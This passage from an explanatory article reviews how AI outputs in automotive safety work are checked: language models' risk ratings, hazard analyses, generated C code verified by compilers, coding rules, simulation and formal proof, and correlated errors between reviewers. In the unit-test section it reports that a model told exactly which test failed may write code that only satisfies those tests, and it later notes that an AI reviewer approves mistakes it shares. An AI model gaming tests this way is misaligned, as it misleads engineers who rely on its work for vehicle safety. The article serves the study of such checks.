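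The risk ratings were also weak. The table gives the results without written reasoning, and its first four columns are macro-F1 scores. F1 combines precision and recall for one class, such as C2, into a number between 0 and 1. Macro-F1 averages it over all classes with equal weight, so a model can't score well by always choosing the most common class.

| Model | Exposure | Severity | Controllability | ASIL | Correct ASIL |
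|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.214 | 0.514 | 0.216 | 0.261 | 41.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.227 | 0.398 | 0.172 | 0.217 | 31.2% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 0.210 | 0.456 | 0.171 | 0.238 | 35.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.210 | 0.393 | 0.127 | 0.208 | 25.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.214 | 0.405 | 0.169 | 0.259 | 38.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.318 | 0.447 | 0.087 | 0.164 | 17.4% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.283 | 0.509 | 0.103 | 0.178 | 23.7% |
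| GLM-5.1 | 0.221 | 0.495 | 0.182 | 0.260 | 41.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 0.210 | 0.471 | 0.080 | 0.135 | 13.2% |

The team also wrote a simple rule-based program for comparison. For severity, it assigns S3 if a pedestrian or cyclist is involved and otherwise goes by the difference in speed. For controllability, it assigns C2 if the car has no driver or the other road user is within the safe distance, and C0 in all other cases. These rules beat 13 of the 18 combinations on controllability and 12 on severity, but only five on ASIL. They are too weak to overrule a model, but a filter could run similar rules alongside the model and send disagreements to an engineer.

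Written reasoning made the controllability scores worse for all nine models. With it, the models also rated 41.0% of the events that deserved ASIL A, B or C as QM, up from 14.9% without it. For ASIL C, the highest rating in the data, the share rose from 10.8% to 39.2%. Yet the same prompt raised Qwen3.5-122B's share of correct ASILs from 23.7% to 53.3%, the best result reported. Both can happen because QM is very common in the data, so a model that chooses it more often can be right more often and still underrate more of the dangerous events. Any test of a filter for ratings should therefore count understated and overstated ratings separately. Reasoning did reduce the average error in the fault time for eight of the nine models.

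Wu and colleagues found two recurring failures in the representative errors they read. One was lost context, where models tended to describe the malfunction correctly but drop the road's curvature, a slippery surface, poor visibility or the surrounding traffic. In one example, the engineers wrote that the car accelerates on a downhill urban road and hits a vehicle 33 metres ahead. The model wrote that it accelerates on a straight urban road and hits the vehicle ahead. The distance was in the scenario, so a field-by-field comparison would show that it was missing from the output. But the scenario as printed in the paper doesn't mention a slope, and if the model never received that detail, comparing input and output can't recover it.

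The other failure was misjudged controllability. In the paper's example, a car at an urban junction is slowing from 40 km/h while a pedestrian or cyclist crosses 33 metres ahead. The engineers rated the event E4, S3 and C1, which gives ASIL B. The model chose C3 and arrived at ASIL D. According to the paper, the model's rating seems to have reflected how bad the collision would be and not the room to avoid it. A rough calculation supports the engineers. At 40 km/h the car covers 11.1 metres per second, so a driver who reacts within a second and brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 20 metres to stop. The unwanted drive force would lengthen that distance, but there are 13 metres to spare.

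If the person is only 10 metres ahead, the car reaches them in 0.9 seconds, before many drivers have touched the brake, so C3 is the right rating. With severity S3 and exposure E4, the event is ASIL D. A model that rates it C2 lowers it to ASIL C, and one that rates it C1 lowers it to ASIL B. The two failures can also compound each other. If the event description leaves out the distance, a reviewer can't tell the 10-metre case from the 33-metre case, and C1 looks reasonable for both.

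The low scores may overstate the models' weakness. The inputs omit the strength of the unwanted force, which affects whether a driver can control the car, and engineers at another company might rate some cases differently. SAFARI also covers only one malfunction. But because it compares nine recent models on the same real industrial cases, it is strong evidence that an engineer has to check a model's ratings, especially for controllability.

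### Missing hazards

SAFARI gives the model the malfunction and the scenario, so the model never has to identify a hazard itself. In a real HARA, someone has to identify each hazard first, and a filter that checks a table row by row won't detect a missing row.

Researchers at Volvo Cars, Chalmers University of Technology and the University of Gothenburg have tried to automate the whole analysis. In *Welcome Your New AI Teammate*, Nouri and Cabrero-Daniel proposed a framework for this and wrote that "expert review remains crucial". In a follow-up paper, *Engineering Safety Requirements for Autonomous Driving with Large Language Models*, Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2024) first asked a GPT model to analyse two functions without giving it a description of either. The analysis of emergency braking, about which there is plenty of public material, listed hazards at the right level of detail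 and covered missing, unwanted and late braking. The analysis of a newer function, which avoids collisions by steering, was incorrect. The team concluded that tests on well-known functions can make a model look better than it is.

The model's definitions of terms such as "hazard", "severity" and "safety goal" were also wrong or too general, so the team put its own definitions in the prompts. It then split the HARA into small tasks for GPT-4. The team recommends fixed rules instead of a language model for steps that need completeness more than creativity, such as combining every malfunction with every scenario. The pipeline produced a full analysis of the steering function in less than a day. Nine safety experts from three companies reviewed the analysis without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it.

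In his doctoral thesis, *Accelerating DevSafeOps for Autonomous Driving via Generative-AI and Synthetic Data*, Nouri (2026) reports that the analysis met most of ten quality criteria on average, but reviewers found irrelevant and badly formulated requirements. A carmaker's safety team later tried an improved version on one of its own functions. The experts found the prototype useful and insisted that people must review its output. This is reasonable evidence about the quality of the hazards on the list. To count the missing hazards, the researchers would also need an independent list for comparison.

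Fraunhofer IESE's *Unlocking Automotive Safety* describes LASAR, a tool that keeps engineers involved throughout. A language model sorts a catalogue of driving situations into relevant and irrelevant ones, and engineers check the sorting so that no important situation is left out. The model then proposes severity, exposure and controllability ratings, with reasons and examples, and engineers can change or approve them. Hillen, Helten and Reich (2024), in *Towards LLM-augmented Situation Space Analysis for the Hazard and Risk Assessment*, call model results "not reliable enough for safety artifacts" without engineers' approval. In their case study, engineers found the reasons and proposals helpful, and Fraunhofer says they had more confidence in the result. Fraunhofer gives no figures for time saved or errors avoided. More confidence could also be a problem, since a convincing explanation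 can persuade an engineer to accept a wrong rating.

*Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety Analysis with Generative AI* (Abbaspour, Arab and Mousavi, 2024) compares four engineers who analysed an emergency braking system by hand with four others who used an AI tool. The manual group took 100 hours and the AI group 20. The paper reports 80% coverage for the manual analysis and 100% for the AI-assisted one, but does not explain how anyone established what a complete list would contain. Only one group used each method, and emergency braking is the sort of familiar function that Nouri and colleagues warn about.

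The published analysis also drops a malfunction between two steps. The tool listed 19, but the next step, which turns malfunctions into hazardous scenarios, has only 18 entries and omits "braking stopped too late". A car that keeps braking after the danger has passed can be hit from behind. The engineers may have had a reason to leave this malfunction out, but the paper doesn't give one. A simple check that every malfunction has at least one scenario or a written justification would have found the omission.

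A filter can apply the same idea before the model starts writing. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* uses STPA, a hazard analysis method that looks for unsafe commands in a system's control loops. A command can be unsafe because a controller fails to give it, gives it when it shouldn't, gives it at the wrong time, or applies it for too long or too briefly. The software creates an empty slot for each combination of controller, command and type of error. The model has to fill each slot with an unsafe command or explain why none applies, so it can't skip one by accident.

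But the model also writes the list of controllers and commands. If it forgets the controller for the electric parking brake, the grid has no slots for that controller and still looks complete. In tests with models from five vendors, the analyses contained between 45 and 183 unsafe commands per system. The number of unsafe commands is a poor measure of how complete an analysis is. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), the prompt even specifies how many the model should write.

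Anyone who measures missing hazards against a reference list written by experts should expect the list to have some errors too, including gaps. The same work had a model link hazards to the losses they could cause, then compared 75 pairs with the examples in the STPA handbook. Some of the model's apparent false alarms were valid links missing from the handbook.

### Conflicts between requirements

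Two reasonable requirements can be impossible to meet together, as in the emergency braking example from Abbaspour and colleagues. One requires the system to start braking within 300 milliseconds of predicting an imminent collision. The other requires it to warn the driver at least two seconds before it brakes. If a pedestrian steps into the road 1.5 seconds before impact, the system can't do both, because a two-second warning would delay braking until half a second after the collision.

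The AI-assisted analysis turned the warning requirement into an ASIL D safety goal, alongside another ASIL D goal for timely braking. A check that compares each goal with the requirement above it would miss the error, because it was already in the input. To catch it, the checker needs both requirements and a scenario in which they conflict.

The same example requires the car to stop from 100 km/h within 40 metres. Even if the brakes act instantly, that takes a deceleration of 9.6 m/s², which is possible only with very good grip. Yet the system must also work in snow, where a car that slows at 3 m/s² needs 129 metres. Software can detect this contradiction if the project stores speed, distance and weather conditions as separate values and someone has supplied the grip for each surface.

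Timing conflicts can also build up across components. Suppose the requirements allow a camera 80 ms to deliver an image, the detection software 150 ms and the brake controller 120 ms. Each component can meet its limit while the chain takes 350 ms, which is too long if the safety concept allows 300 ms. Petrovic and colleagues list exceeded time budgets among the faults that event chains could reveal. The filter would have to add up the times along the chain, so it needs the architecture as well as the individual requirements.

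### Understated and overstated ASILs

An ASIL that is too high wastes time and money. The team may add a redundant channel, run stricter tests and pay for an outside assessment that the function does not need. The extra work can delay a useful safety function or lead the company to drop it, so overstating risk isn't always the safe choice. But the people who have to do the work have a good reason to question the rating. An ASIL that is too low makes everyone's job easier and removes some of the tests and reviews that might have exposed the mistake, so it may stay hidden until someone is hurt.

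The effect of a single wrong rating depends on the other events under the same safety goal. As Abbaspour and colleagues explain, ISO 26262 gives a safety goal the highest ASIL among the hazards it covers. Their goal for a timely braking response covers three events rated D and one rated C. If a model underrates one of the three D events, the goal remains at ASIL D. If it underestimates the danger of late braking in general, it can underrate all three and so lower the goal's rating. Overrating a single event as D is enough to raise a whole goal. Consistent underrating is therefore the main way a goal ends up rated too low, while scattered errors tend to push goals upwards.

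A filter can use this asymmetry to decide which ratings to escalate. Every zero for severity, exposure or controllability deserves an engineer's attention, because it removes the event from the ASIL table whatever the other two ratings are. An event rated S3 and E4 drops from ASIL C to QM if the model writes C0 instead of C2. Combinations just below the ASIL A boundary also deserve review. Of the 18 combinations in the table that give QM, eight would become ASIL A if one of the three ratings rose by one step.

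## Checking AI-written code

Software can check code more thoroughly than most other AI outputs in vehicle development, because code has a fixed grammar and a computer can run it. A filter for generated code usually starts with cheap checks and moves on to slower ones:

| Check | What a pass shows | What it assumes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compilation | The code obeys the language's grammar and type rules | The compiler works correctly and has the right settings | What the code does |
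| Coding rules | The code avoids the risky constructs that the checker recognises | The checker interprets the rules correctly | Whether the code meets its requirement |
| Unit tests | The code returns the expected results for the tested inputs | The expected results are right | All other inputs |
| Simulation | The car met the criteria in the simulated scenarios | The simulator behaves like a real car on a real road | Other scenarios and the timing of the real control unit |
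| Formal proof | The code meets its formal specification for every permitted input | The specification, the proof tool and the compiler are right | Anything the specification omits |

The order is only a rough guide to strength. Take AEB-112, the faulty requirement that triggers full braking 0.6 s before impact when the car needs about a second. A language model might implement it with this invented C function:

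```c
bool request_full_braking(int32_t distance_cm, int32_t speed_cm_s)
{
    return (distance_cm * 10) < (speed_cm_s * 6);
}
```

The function requests braking if the time to collision is below 0.6 s, with the formula rearranged to avoid a division. This meets AEB-112, but the requirement itself is faulty, so the car still hits the pedestrian. The code can compile, pass a rule checker and even be formally proved to meet the requirement, but a simulation with a pedestrian in the road would expose the fault.

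### Compilation

A compiler rejects code with syntax errors, undeclared names or mismatched types, so it catches many hallucinated interfaces. Code from smaller models often fails this check. In *Tool-Guided Retrieval-Augmented Repair for Securing LLM-Generated C Code* (2026), 27% of the C programs from Qwen2.5, 42% of those from DeepSeek Coder and 46% of those from CodeLlama did not compile.

Code that compiles is not necessarily safe to run. The same paper reports security defect rates between 28% and 49%, depending on the model, as measured with the analyser CodeQL. The most common defects were missing input checks and unsafe memory operations, such as copying text without checking that it fits. CodeQL did not examine programs that failed to compile, so the paper lists them separately instead of counting them as free of defects.

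Some errors depend on the chip. If the braking function used plain `int`, it would still compile for a processor on which `int` has only 16 bits, but `distance_cm * 10` would overflow whenever the pedestrian was more than about 33 metres away.

### Coding rules

The type `int32_t` avoids this problem because it always has 32 bits, and the MISRA C coding guidelines recommend types of this kind. These guidelines, from the Motor Industry Software Reliability Association, define a subset of C without many error-prone constructs. Amilon, Sevenhuijsen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Contract Based Verification of Non-functional Requirements for Embedded Automotive C Code* that MISRA C consists of rules and directives. A rule concerns the code itself, while a directive may require other evidence, such as documents that link the code to its requirements. Mandatory guidelines allow no exceptions,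 "required" guidelines allow deviations that the project justifies, and "advisory" guidelines are recommendations. Static analysers, which examine code without running it, can check only some of the rules.

AUTOSAR is a partnership of carmakers and suppliers that standardises the structure of vehicle software. In its layered architecture, application code reaches the hardware only through defined interfaces. The braking function would get the distance from such an interface instead of reading the radar chip directly. AUTOSAR has also published guidelines for the C++14 programming language.

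A model may break these rules even when the prompt asks for full compliance. Umer (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models*, asked five chatbots to write C++ code for checksums, which show whether data changed in transit between computers. The prompt asked for code that was "100% compliant" with MISRA C++. The analyser PC-lint Plus then checked the code against the 2008 edition of the rules.

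| Chatbot | Lines of code | Violations | Did the code build? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 60 | 13 | No, 2 errors |
| ChatGPT | 69 | 18 | Yes |
| Copilot | 68 | 25 | Yes, 2 warnings |
| Gemini | 65 | 32 | Yes |
| Meta AI | 52 | 67 | Yes, 3 warnings |

DeepSeek's code had the fewest violations but did not build, so a filter that ranked these programs by violations alone would have put an unusable one first.

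The counts are also higher than the number of separate mistakes, because twelve of ChatGPT's 18 violations came from a single line of test data. Only one violation of a required rule was in the checksum algorithms, and ChatGPT corrected it when Umer quoted the rule and the faulty line. Each chatbot had one attempt at one task, and the models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are now old. The experiment is a good reason to run a checker on every output, but it doesn't measure how often current models break the rules.

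### The AUMOVIO study

A newer study comes from Amazon Web Services and AUMOVIO, the supplier that Continental spun off in 2025. In *Generation and Verification*, Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues (2026) describe a coding assistant with three tools:

- Generate writes a function from its signature, its documentation and the linked requirements.
- Edit changes or extends existing code.
- Verify checks code against a set of rules.

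The assistant's AI agent can call all three, but developers can also run `verify` themselves on any code. The team gives them this option because a model is poorly placed to judge whether its own code needs scrutiny.

The test data came from AUMOVIO's production code. Comments in that code cite requirement numbers, so software could fetch the full text of each requirement and add it to the prompt, together with any linked diagram of the intended behaviour. This produced more than 6,000 functions. The team held back 822 of them for testing, 574 in C and 248 in C++.

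The team used Claude Sonnet 4, Amazon Nova Pro and one version of Qwen3 32B with only a prompt. Two other versions of Qwen3 32B had the prompt and were also fine-tuned, or trained further, on AUMOVIO's functions. For one of these, the team first removed near-duplicate functions.

The scoring used two sets of rules. The coding rules, 57 for C and 107 for C++, cover practices such as checking memory addresses before use. The architecture rules, 37 for C and 30 for C++, cover layers, interfaces and the separation of modules. MISRA and AUTOSAR inspired both sets, but the checkers only search the code for text patterns, so a pass does not show compliance with either standard. The table gives the average number of violations per function.

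| Author of the code | C, coding | C, architecture | C++, coding | C++, architecture | Seconds per function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B, prompt only | 1.22 | 0.54 | 1.73 | 0.10 | 110 |
| Qwen3 32B, fine-tuned | 1.31 | 0.84 | 1.81 | 0.09 | 94 |
| Qwen3 32B, fine-tuned without near-duplicates | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.25 | 0.02 | 85 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, prompt only | 1.80 | 1.84 | 2.61 | 0.12 | 29 |
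| Nova Pro, prompt only | 1.63 | 1.48 | 2.88 | 0.24 | 15 |
| AUMOVIO's engineers | 2.45 | 2.20 | 0.84 | 0.06 | – |

Every model's C code scored better on the checker than the engineers' code, which is in production vehicles. Zinovyeva and colleagues argue that this doesn't mean the models write better C, because much of the difference comes from defensive checks. A C function often receives a pointer, the memory address of some data, and using an empty pointer can crash the program. The generated functions tend to check their pointers every time. Engineers frequently leave the check out because the calling function has already made it. The checker doesn't have access to the calling function, so it counts the missing check as a violation. Repeating every check also adds branches, which take up memory and make the code's running time harder to analyse.

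The comparison also favours the models because their prompts contained the rules that the checkers later used for scoring, with examples of code that follows the rules and code that breaks them. The engineers had written their functions before the assistant existed.

The engineers' C++ code had the fewest coding violations. The C++ rules give more weight to the company's own interface conventions, which its engineers follow routinely. Fine-tuning on the company's code may help a model learn these conventions, but the differences between the three Qwen versions are small, and the team did not test their statistical significance.

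The study reports no compilation results or unit tests, and it did not check whether the functions meet the requirements in their prompts, so a function with the wrong braking threshold would lose no points. The violation counts are therefore evidence about coding style at one company. The team recommends such checkers only as a quick filter before code goes into the shared codebase, and production use still requires established analysers.

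Nine AUMOVIO developers also tried the assistant on their own projects for two weeks and then answered a survey. On average, they rated the experience 3.89 out of 5 and their willingness to recommend it 4.00. Four used it daily and four rarely. One said the output always conformed to the rules, and five said it did most of the time. Six of the eight who answered the question about versions preferred the prompt-only ones. Speed may explain this, because the versions that ran on Amazon's hosted models answered in 15 to 29 seconds, while the fine-tuned ones took 85 to 94.

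Verify received four of ten mentions, and generate and edit received three each. A lead of one mention among nine people is too small to support the paper's claim that verify was the most-used tool. The more informative finding is that developers ran verify on code written by people, which a tool limited to generation would not have allowed. The team has no usage logs and no record of how much generated code the developers kept.

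### Unit tests

A unit test calls a function with chosen inputs and compares the result with an expected one. The source of the expected result matters as much as the number of tests. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h and a pedestrian is standing 12 metres ahead, 0.86 s away. A tester who works from requirement AEB-112 expects no braking yet, so the function passes. But the same function fails if the tester works from the parent requirement, that the car must stop in time, and therefore expects braking.

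Kirchner and Knoll (2025), of the Technical University of Munich, put unit tests at the end of a series of checks in *Generating Automotive Code*. They had Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a model small enough to run on a company's own computers, write an adaptive cruise control function in C++. This function keeps the car at a suitable distance from the vehicle in front. The software checked each version in the following order:

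1. Does the code contain the required function under the right name?
2. Does it compile?
3. Does it pass the analyser Cppcheck, including its MISRA rules?
4. Does it pass the unit tests?

After a failure, the model received feedback and wrote a new version. Over three independent runs, it needed an average of 16.3 iterations to pass all the checks. The structure and compilation checks took about two iterations each, Cppcheck took 4.3, and the unit tests took eight. Kirchner and Knoll advise against telling the model exactly which test failed and how, because it might then write code that satisfies only those tests. Withholding the details reduces that risk, but repeated attempts against the same tests can still produce code that merely passes them.

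### Simulation

The three finished cruise control functions then drove a car in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, behind a vehicle whose behaviour varied at random. The car had to stay back by at least a fixed minimum distance or the distance it covers in a minimum time gap, whichever was larger. Kirchner and Knoll set the normal following distance to 10 metres. Except in an emergency stop, the car's acceleration and braking had to stay below 5 m/s².

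All three functions kept a distance of about 10 metres, mostly between 8 and 12, and never braked harder than 5 m/s², even in emergencies. Under the framework, software reaches a "Safe State" when it passes both the static checks and the simulation.

The evidence does not fully support that label. A 10-metre gap may be too short in ordinary traffic. If the minimum time gap is 0.8 s, 10 metres is enough only up to 45 km/h. If both cars drive at 50 km/h, 10 metres apart, and the front car brakes at 9 m/s², it stops after 10.7 metres, so the following car has 20.7 metres to stop. If the following car starts braking after 0.2 s and never exceeds 5 m/s², it needs 22.1 metres and hits the front car, unless a separate emergency braking function takes over. The simulation can reveal this only if someone includes the scenario and counts a collision as a failure. Kirchner and Knoll leave mathematical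 proof and real-world driving tests to future work.

The Volvo Cars and university researchers who tried to automate hazard analysis also use simulation to discard bad code before an engineer spends time on it. In *Large Language Models in Code Co-generation for Safe Autonomous Vehicles*, Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 and five open models write controllers for four driving functions, with 20 attempts per model at each function (480 in total). They used Python, partly so that nobody could copy the code into a production car. An attempt succeeded only if the program compiled, ran and passed all its test cases in the traffic simulator esmini.

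| Function | GPT-4, successes out of 20 | Best open model, successes out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Brake above a set speed | 20 | 17 |
| Move to the right if another vehicle is in the lane | 18 | 2 at most |
| Adapt speed to the vehicle in front | 6 | 3 |
| Avoid a collision by changing lanes | 1 | 0 |

For the two harder functions, another car cuts in and brakes while the test car drives at 40, 80 or 120 km/h. This leaves 0.4 s to brake, less than a skilled driver needs to react. Further scenarios for the lane-change function add a third vehicle that blocks the way out. Other scenarios contain no danger, so a program that brakes or changes lanes without a reason also fails.

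The faults are more useful today than the success rates, since GPT-4 and the open models are old. Several programs divided by the difference in speed between two cars, so they crashed with a division by zero when the speeds were equal. CodeGemma often treated the first car in a list as the one ahead, wherever it was. Some programs split one lane change into two requests, and the car moved over two lanes and left the road. Code with any of these faults still compiles. Nouri and colleagues deliberately left the right threshold values out of the prompt, and some of GPT-4's programs failed because they used bad ones, such as a time to collision that made the car change lanes too late. The simulator caught this mistake, which is the same kind as the 0.6 s in AEB-112.

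An engineer reviews each program that passes the seven scenarios, because those scenarios can't cover normal traffic. The team also suggests mixing failed programs into the review to check whether engineers still notice faults or have come to trust whatever the pipeline sends them. The team did not measure how many faulty programs pass all the scenarios, so the filter's recall is unknown.

### Formal proof

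Tests and simulations try selected cases, whereas a formal proof covers every input that the specification permits. The specification takes the form of a contract, which engineers can write above the function in ACSL, a formal language for describing C code. A contract for the braking function could look like this:

```c
/*@ requires 0 <= distance_cm <= 20000;
    requires 0 <= speed_cm_s <= 7000;
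    assigns \nothing;
    ensures \result != 0 <==> distance_cm * 10 < speed_cm_s * 6;
*/
```

The two `requires` lines are the precondition. They limit the distance to 200 metres and the closing speed to 252 km/h, and the caller must respect these limits. The `assigns` line forbids the function from changing any data outside itself. The `ensures` line is the postcondition, which must hold when the function ends. It states that the function requests braking exactly when the time to collision is below 0.6 s.

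Frama-C, an open-source tool for analysing C, works backwards through the code from the postcondition to produce formulas that must be true for every permitted input. Further formulas rule out runtime errors such as overflow. Here, `distance_cm * 10` can't exceed 200,000, which fits into 32 bits. An automatic prover such as Z3 then tries to prove each formula. The two inputs have about 140 million permitted combinations, and a successful proof covers them all. If the model had written `<=` instead of `<`, the proof would fail because of the inputs at exactly 0.6 s, which a tester could easily overlook. A failed proof doesn't always mean that the code is wrong, since the prover may run out of time.

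The proof succeeds for the function as written, but the contract repeats the number from AEB-112, so the code and the contract contain the same mistake. The guarantee also depends on the precondition. If another part of the software passes in a distance of 300 metres, the proof no longer applies.

### Proofs of generated code at Scania

The truck maker Scania and KTH in Stockholm have combined such proofs with language models. In *VeCoGen*, Sevenhuijsen, Etemadi and Nyberg (2024) gave a model a contract and an English description of the same function. The model wrote ten candidate programs, which a compiler and Frama-C checked. If none passed, the model received the error messages for one of the most promising candidates and tried again, for up to ten rounds.

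With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the tool solved 13 of 15 problems from programming contests, nine of them without feedback. With GPT-4o it solved 14, and with Llama 3.1 70B it solved all 15. The problems were small and needed no loops, which usually require extra annotations before Frama-C can prove anything about them. Even so, the contracts had a median length of 25 lines, compared with nine for the reference solutions. The team selected only problems whose contracts an expert could write within three hours.

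The paper's introductory example shows how a contract can differ from what its author meant. In the English text, the program must add two numbers between one and a million, but the contract covers only numbers from 0 to 1,000. A program that returned 0 for larger inputs would pass the proof.

In *Towards Specification-Driven LLM-Based Generation of Embedded Automotive Software*, Patil, Ung and Nyberg (2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo on three modules of real Scania vehicle software, each 150 to 400 lines long. The modules handle a fluid-level warning, the brake lights and the power steering backup. Each model wrote every module seven times, from different combinations of formal and ordinary specifications, with no chance to correct errors. Of the 42 programs, 35 compiled and Frama-C fully verified 12. Ten of those 12 were for the steering backup, the shortest module.

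In a larger follow-up, *Generating Safety-Critical Automotive C-programs using LLMs with Formal Verification*, Sevenhuijsen, Patil and colleagues (2025) tested ten models with four kinds of prompt on three safety-critical modules. The proof succeeded for 540 of 800 programs (68%) in one module, but for only 59 (7%) and 46 (6%) of 800 in the other two, so the success rate for one module doesn't predict the rate for another. A low rate takes more computing time but isn't dangerous in itself, because the filter rejects any program it can't prove.

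### What the specification has to cover

The danger is that a program can pass the proof and still do something nobody wanted. Patil and colleagues used another tool to test whether the generated programs behaved like Scania's handwritten ones, but it could not show this for any of them. This was partly because the generated programs stored some values differently and the tool can fail on equivalent programs with different structures. But the team also found that the specifications did not describe everything the handwritten code does. Five proven versions of the steering backup fell into three groups, and the tool could show equivalent behaviour only within a group. The team concludes that the specification allowed several interpretations.

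A human programmer fills gaps in the specification with knowledge of the truck, which the model lacks. Patil and colleagues consider complete specifications rare in industry, and they do not settle whether writing them takes less effort than the model saves. For a module at ASIL D, the effort may still be worthwhile, because a proof that the code meets its specification also covers inputs that no test would include.

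A contract that fully describes a function's results doesn't cover how the function may interact with other software, so code can satisfy it and still call a function in another module that it should never call. For the 2026 follow-up, Amilon and colleagues therefore drew up 17 rules for the flow of control and data between modules. Some of the rules address faults found in earlier AI-written code at Scania. Engineers write an additional contract that lists which outside functions a module may call and in what order, for example that it must set up a sensor before reading it. A new plugin for Frama-C checks the code against this contract. The team applied the method to two Scania modules, and in preliminary experiments two popular language models produced versions that passed every check. The method fills a gap in the original contracts, but engineers must write another specification and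 keep it correct.

Language models can draft the specifications too. *AutoICE* (2025) has a model write both the C code and its formal contract, because writing contracts by hand takes a lot of effort and expertise. If the model misreads the requirement, it may put the same error into both, and the proof will succeed. *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models* (2025) includes a step where a person can compare the formal version with the original requirement before software checks the code. This can catch a mistranslation, but an engineer who compares the contract above with AEB-112 will find 0.6 s in both and approve it.

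## Second reviewers and whether their errors are independent

A contract that repeats the 0.6 s from AEB-112 can't reveal that 0.6 s is too late. A reviewer has to judge whether the number makes sense for a car and a pedestrian. Many other errors of meaning, including wrong controllability ratings and missing hazards, also need a reviewer, either an engineer or another language model such as NVIDIA's requirements reviewer. The value of adding a second reviewer depends on whether it misses the same errors as the first.

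### Organisation, method and error

Reviewers are organisationally independent if they answer to different managers and have no stake in each other's results. ISO 26262 requires this for the functional safety assessment at ASIL D. For language models, the nearest equivalent is to use models from different companies.

Reviewers are independent in method if they examine an output in different ways. For example, a language model might read a requirement while a program recalculates the braking distance.

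Two reviewers' errors are independent if reviewer B is equally likely to miss a defect whether or not reviewer A missed it. In symbols, P(B misses | A misses) = P(B misses).

Separate organisations don't guarantee independent errors. If AEB-112 wrongly specifies 0.6 s, a supplier's engineer and an outside assessor who both compare the braking code with it will find the same figure in each and approve the code. Different methods don't guarantee independence either, since a unit test, a formal proof and a language model's review will all pass the code if they all use AEB-112 as their reference. This is a common-cause error, which two checkers, or a generator and its checker, both make for the same reason. Besides a faulty reference document, the cause can be shared training data, the same textbook or a detail that neither reviewer received.

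### Fifty faulty outputs and two reviewers

Suppose a model produces 50 faulty outputs, and reviewers A and B each miss 10% of them. The filter blocks an output if either reviewer objects. The table compares a case in which their misses are independent with one in which B misses 60% of the faulty outputs that A missed.

| Of 50 faulty outputs | Independent misses | B misses 60% of A's misses |
|---|---|---|
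| Both reviewers catch | 40.5 | 43 |
| Only A catches | 4.5 | 2 |
| Only B catches | 4.5 | 2 |
| Neither catches | 0.5 | 3 |

Six times as many faulty outputs get through in the 60% case, although each reviewer still misses five, so testing the reviewers separately would not reveal the difference. How often they agree would also be misleading, because they give the same verdict on 46 of the 50 outputs when their errors overlap and on only 41 when the errors are independent. B is still worth having in both cases, since A alone would let five through.

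Errors can overlap without any contact between the reviewers. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) explains that some cases are harder than others, so a failure by one party makes it more likely that the case is a hard one. Suppose 40 of 50 defects are easy and each reviewer misses 2.5% of them, while the other ten are hard and each reviewer misses 40%. Each reviewer then misses five defects in total. Even if their misses are independent within each group, both reviewers miss the same 0.025 easy defects and 1.6 hard ones on average, which is more than three times the 0.5 predicted by multiplying their overall miss rates of 10%.

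### Programs written separately

Software engineers faced this problem decades before language models. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program from one specification, all versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. This should make the system very reliable if the versions fail independently.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They could consult any books but could not discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random test cases and then ran on a million more. Six versions never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than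 99.9% of the time. But several versions failed on the same input far more often than independence predicts, and on some inputs eight failed together. The students had also named surprisingly similar parts of the problem as the hardest.

Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses them of misstating it. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They tried 69 combinations of agent software, language model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200-case entry test. If the programs had failed independently, at least two would have failed on the same input about 115 times, but this happened 429 times.

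Most of the failing programs contained the same geometric mistake. The programs had to determine whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Programs written in different languages often still failed on the same inputs. Of the 146 cross-language pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 81 had exactly the same set of failing inputs.

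Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But one program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for more than half of all the single-program failures, so much of the improvement comes from outvoting it. The worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs, because a majority vote doesn't remove a mistake that two members share.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) measured the same effect on 224 programming problems with twelve models. Single programs passed every test in 88% of cases, and majority votes of five did so in 91%. This increase was 44% of the gain independent failures would have brought. When all five programs came from one model, the share was only 24%. Failures also overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted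 input. Mixing prompting styles made almost no difference, so a company that asks the same model again in different words gains little independence.

Testing can't easily show that reviewers' errors are independent when the reviewers miss very few defects. If two reviewers each miss one defect in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both will miss one in a million. To confirm that rate with 95% confidence, a team would need to test them on about three million defects and see no joint misses. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* likewise argues that, at the reliability life-critical software needs, experiments cannot justify the assumption that separately written versions fail independently.

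### Errors that language models share

Language models share many errors even when different companies built them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. When one model was used to mark the others' answers, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given that answer too. An AI reviewer can likewise approve a faulty requirement if it would have made the same mistake.

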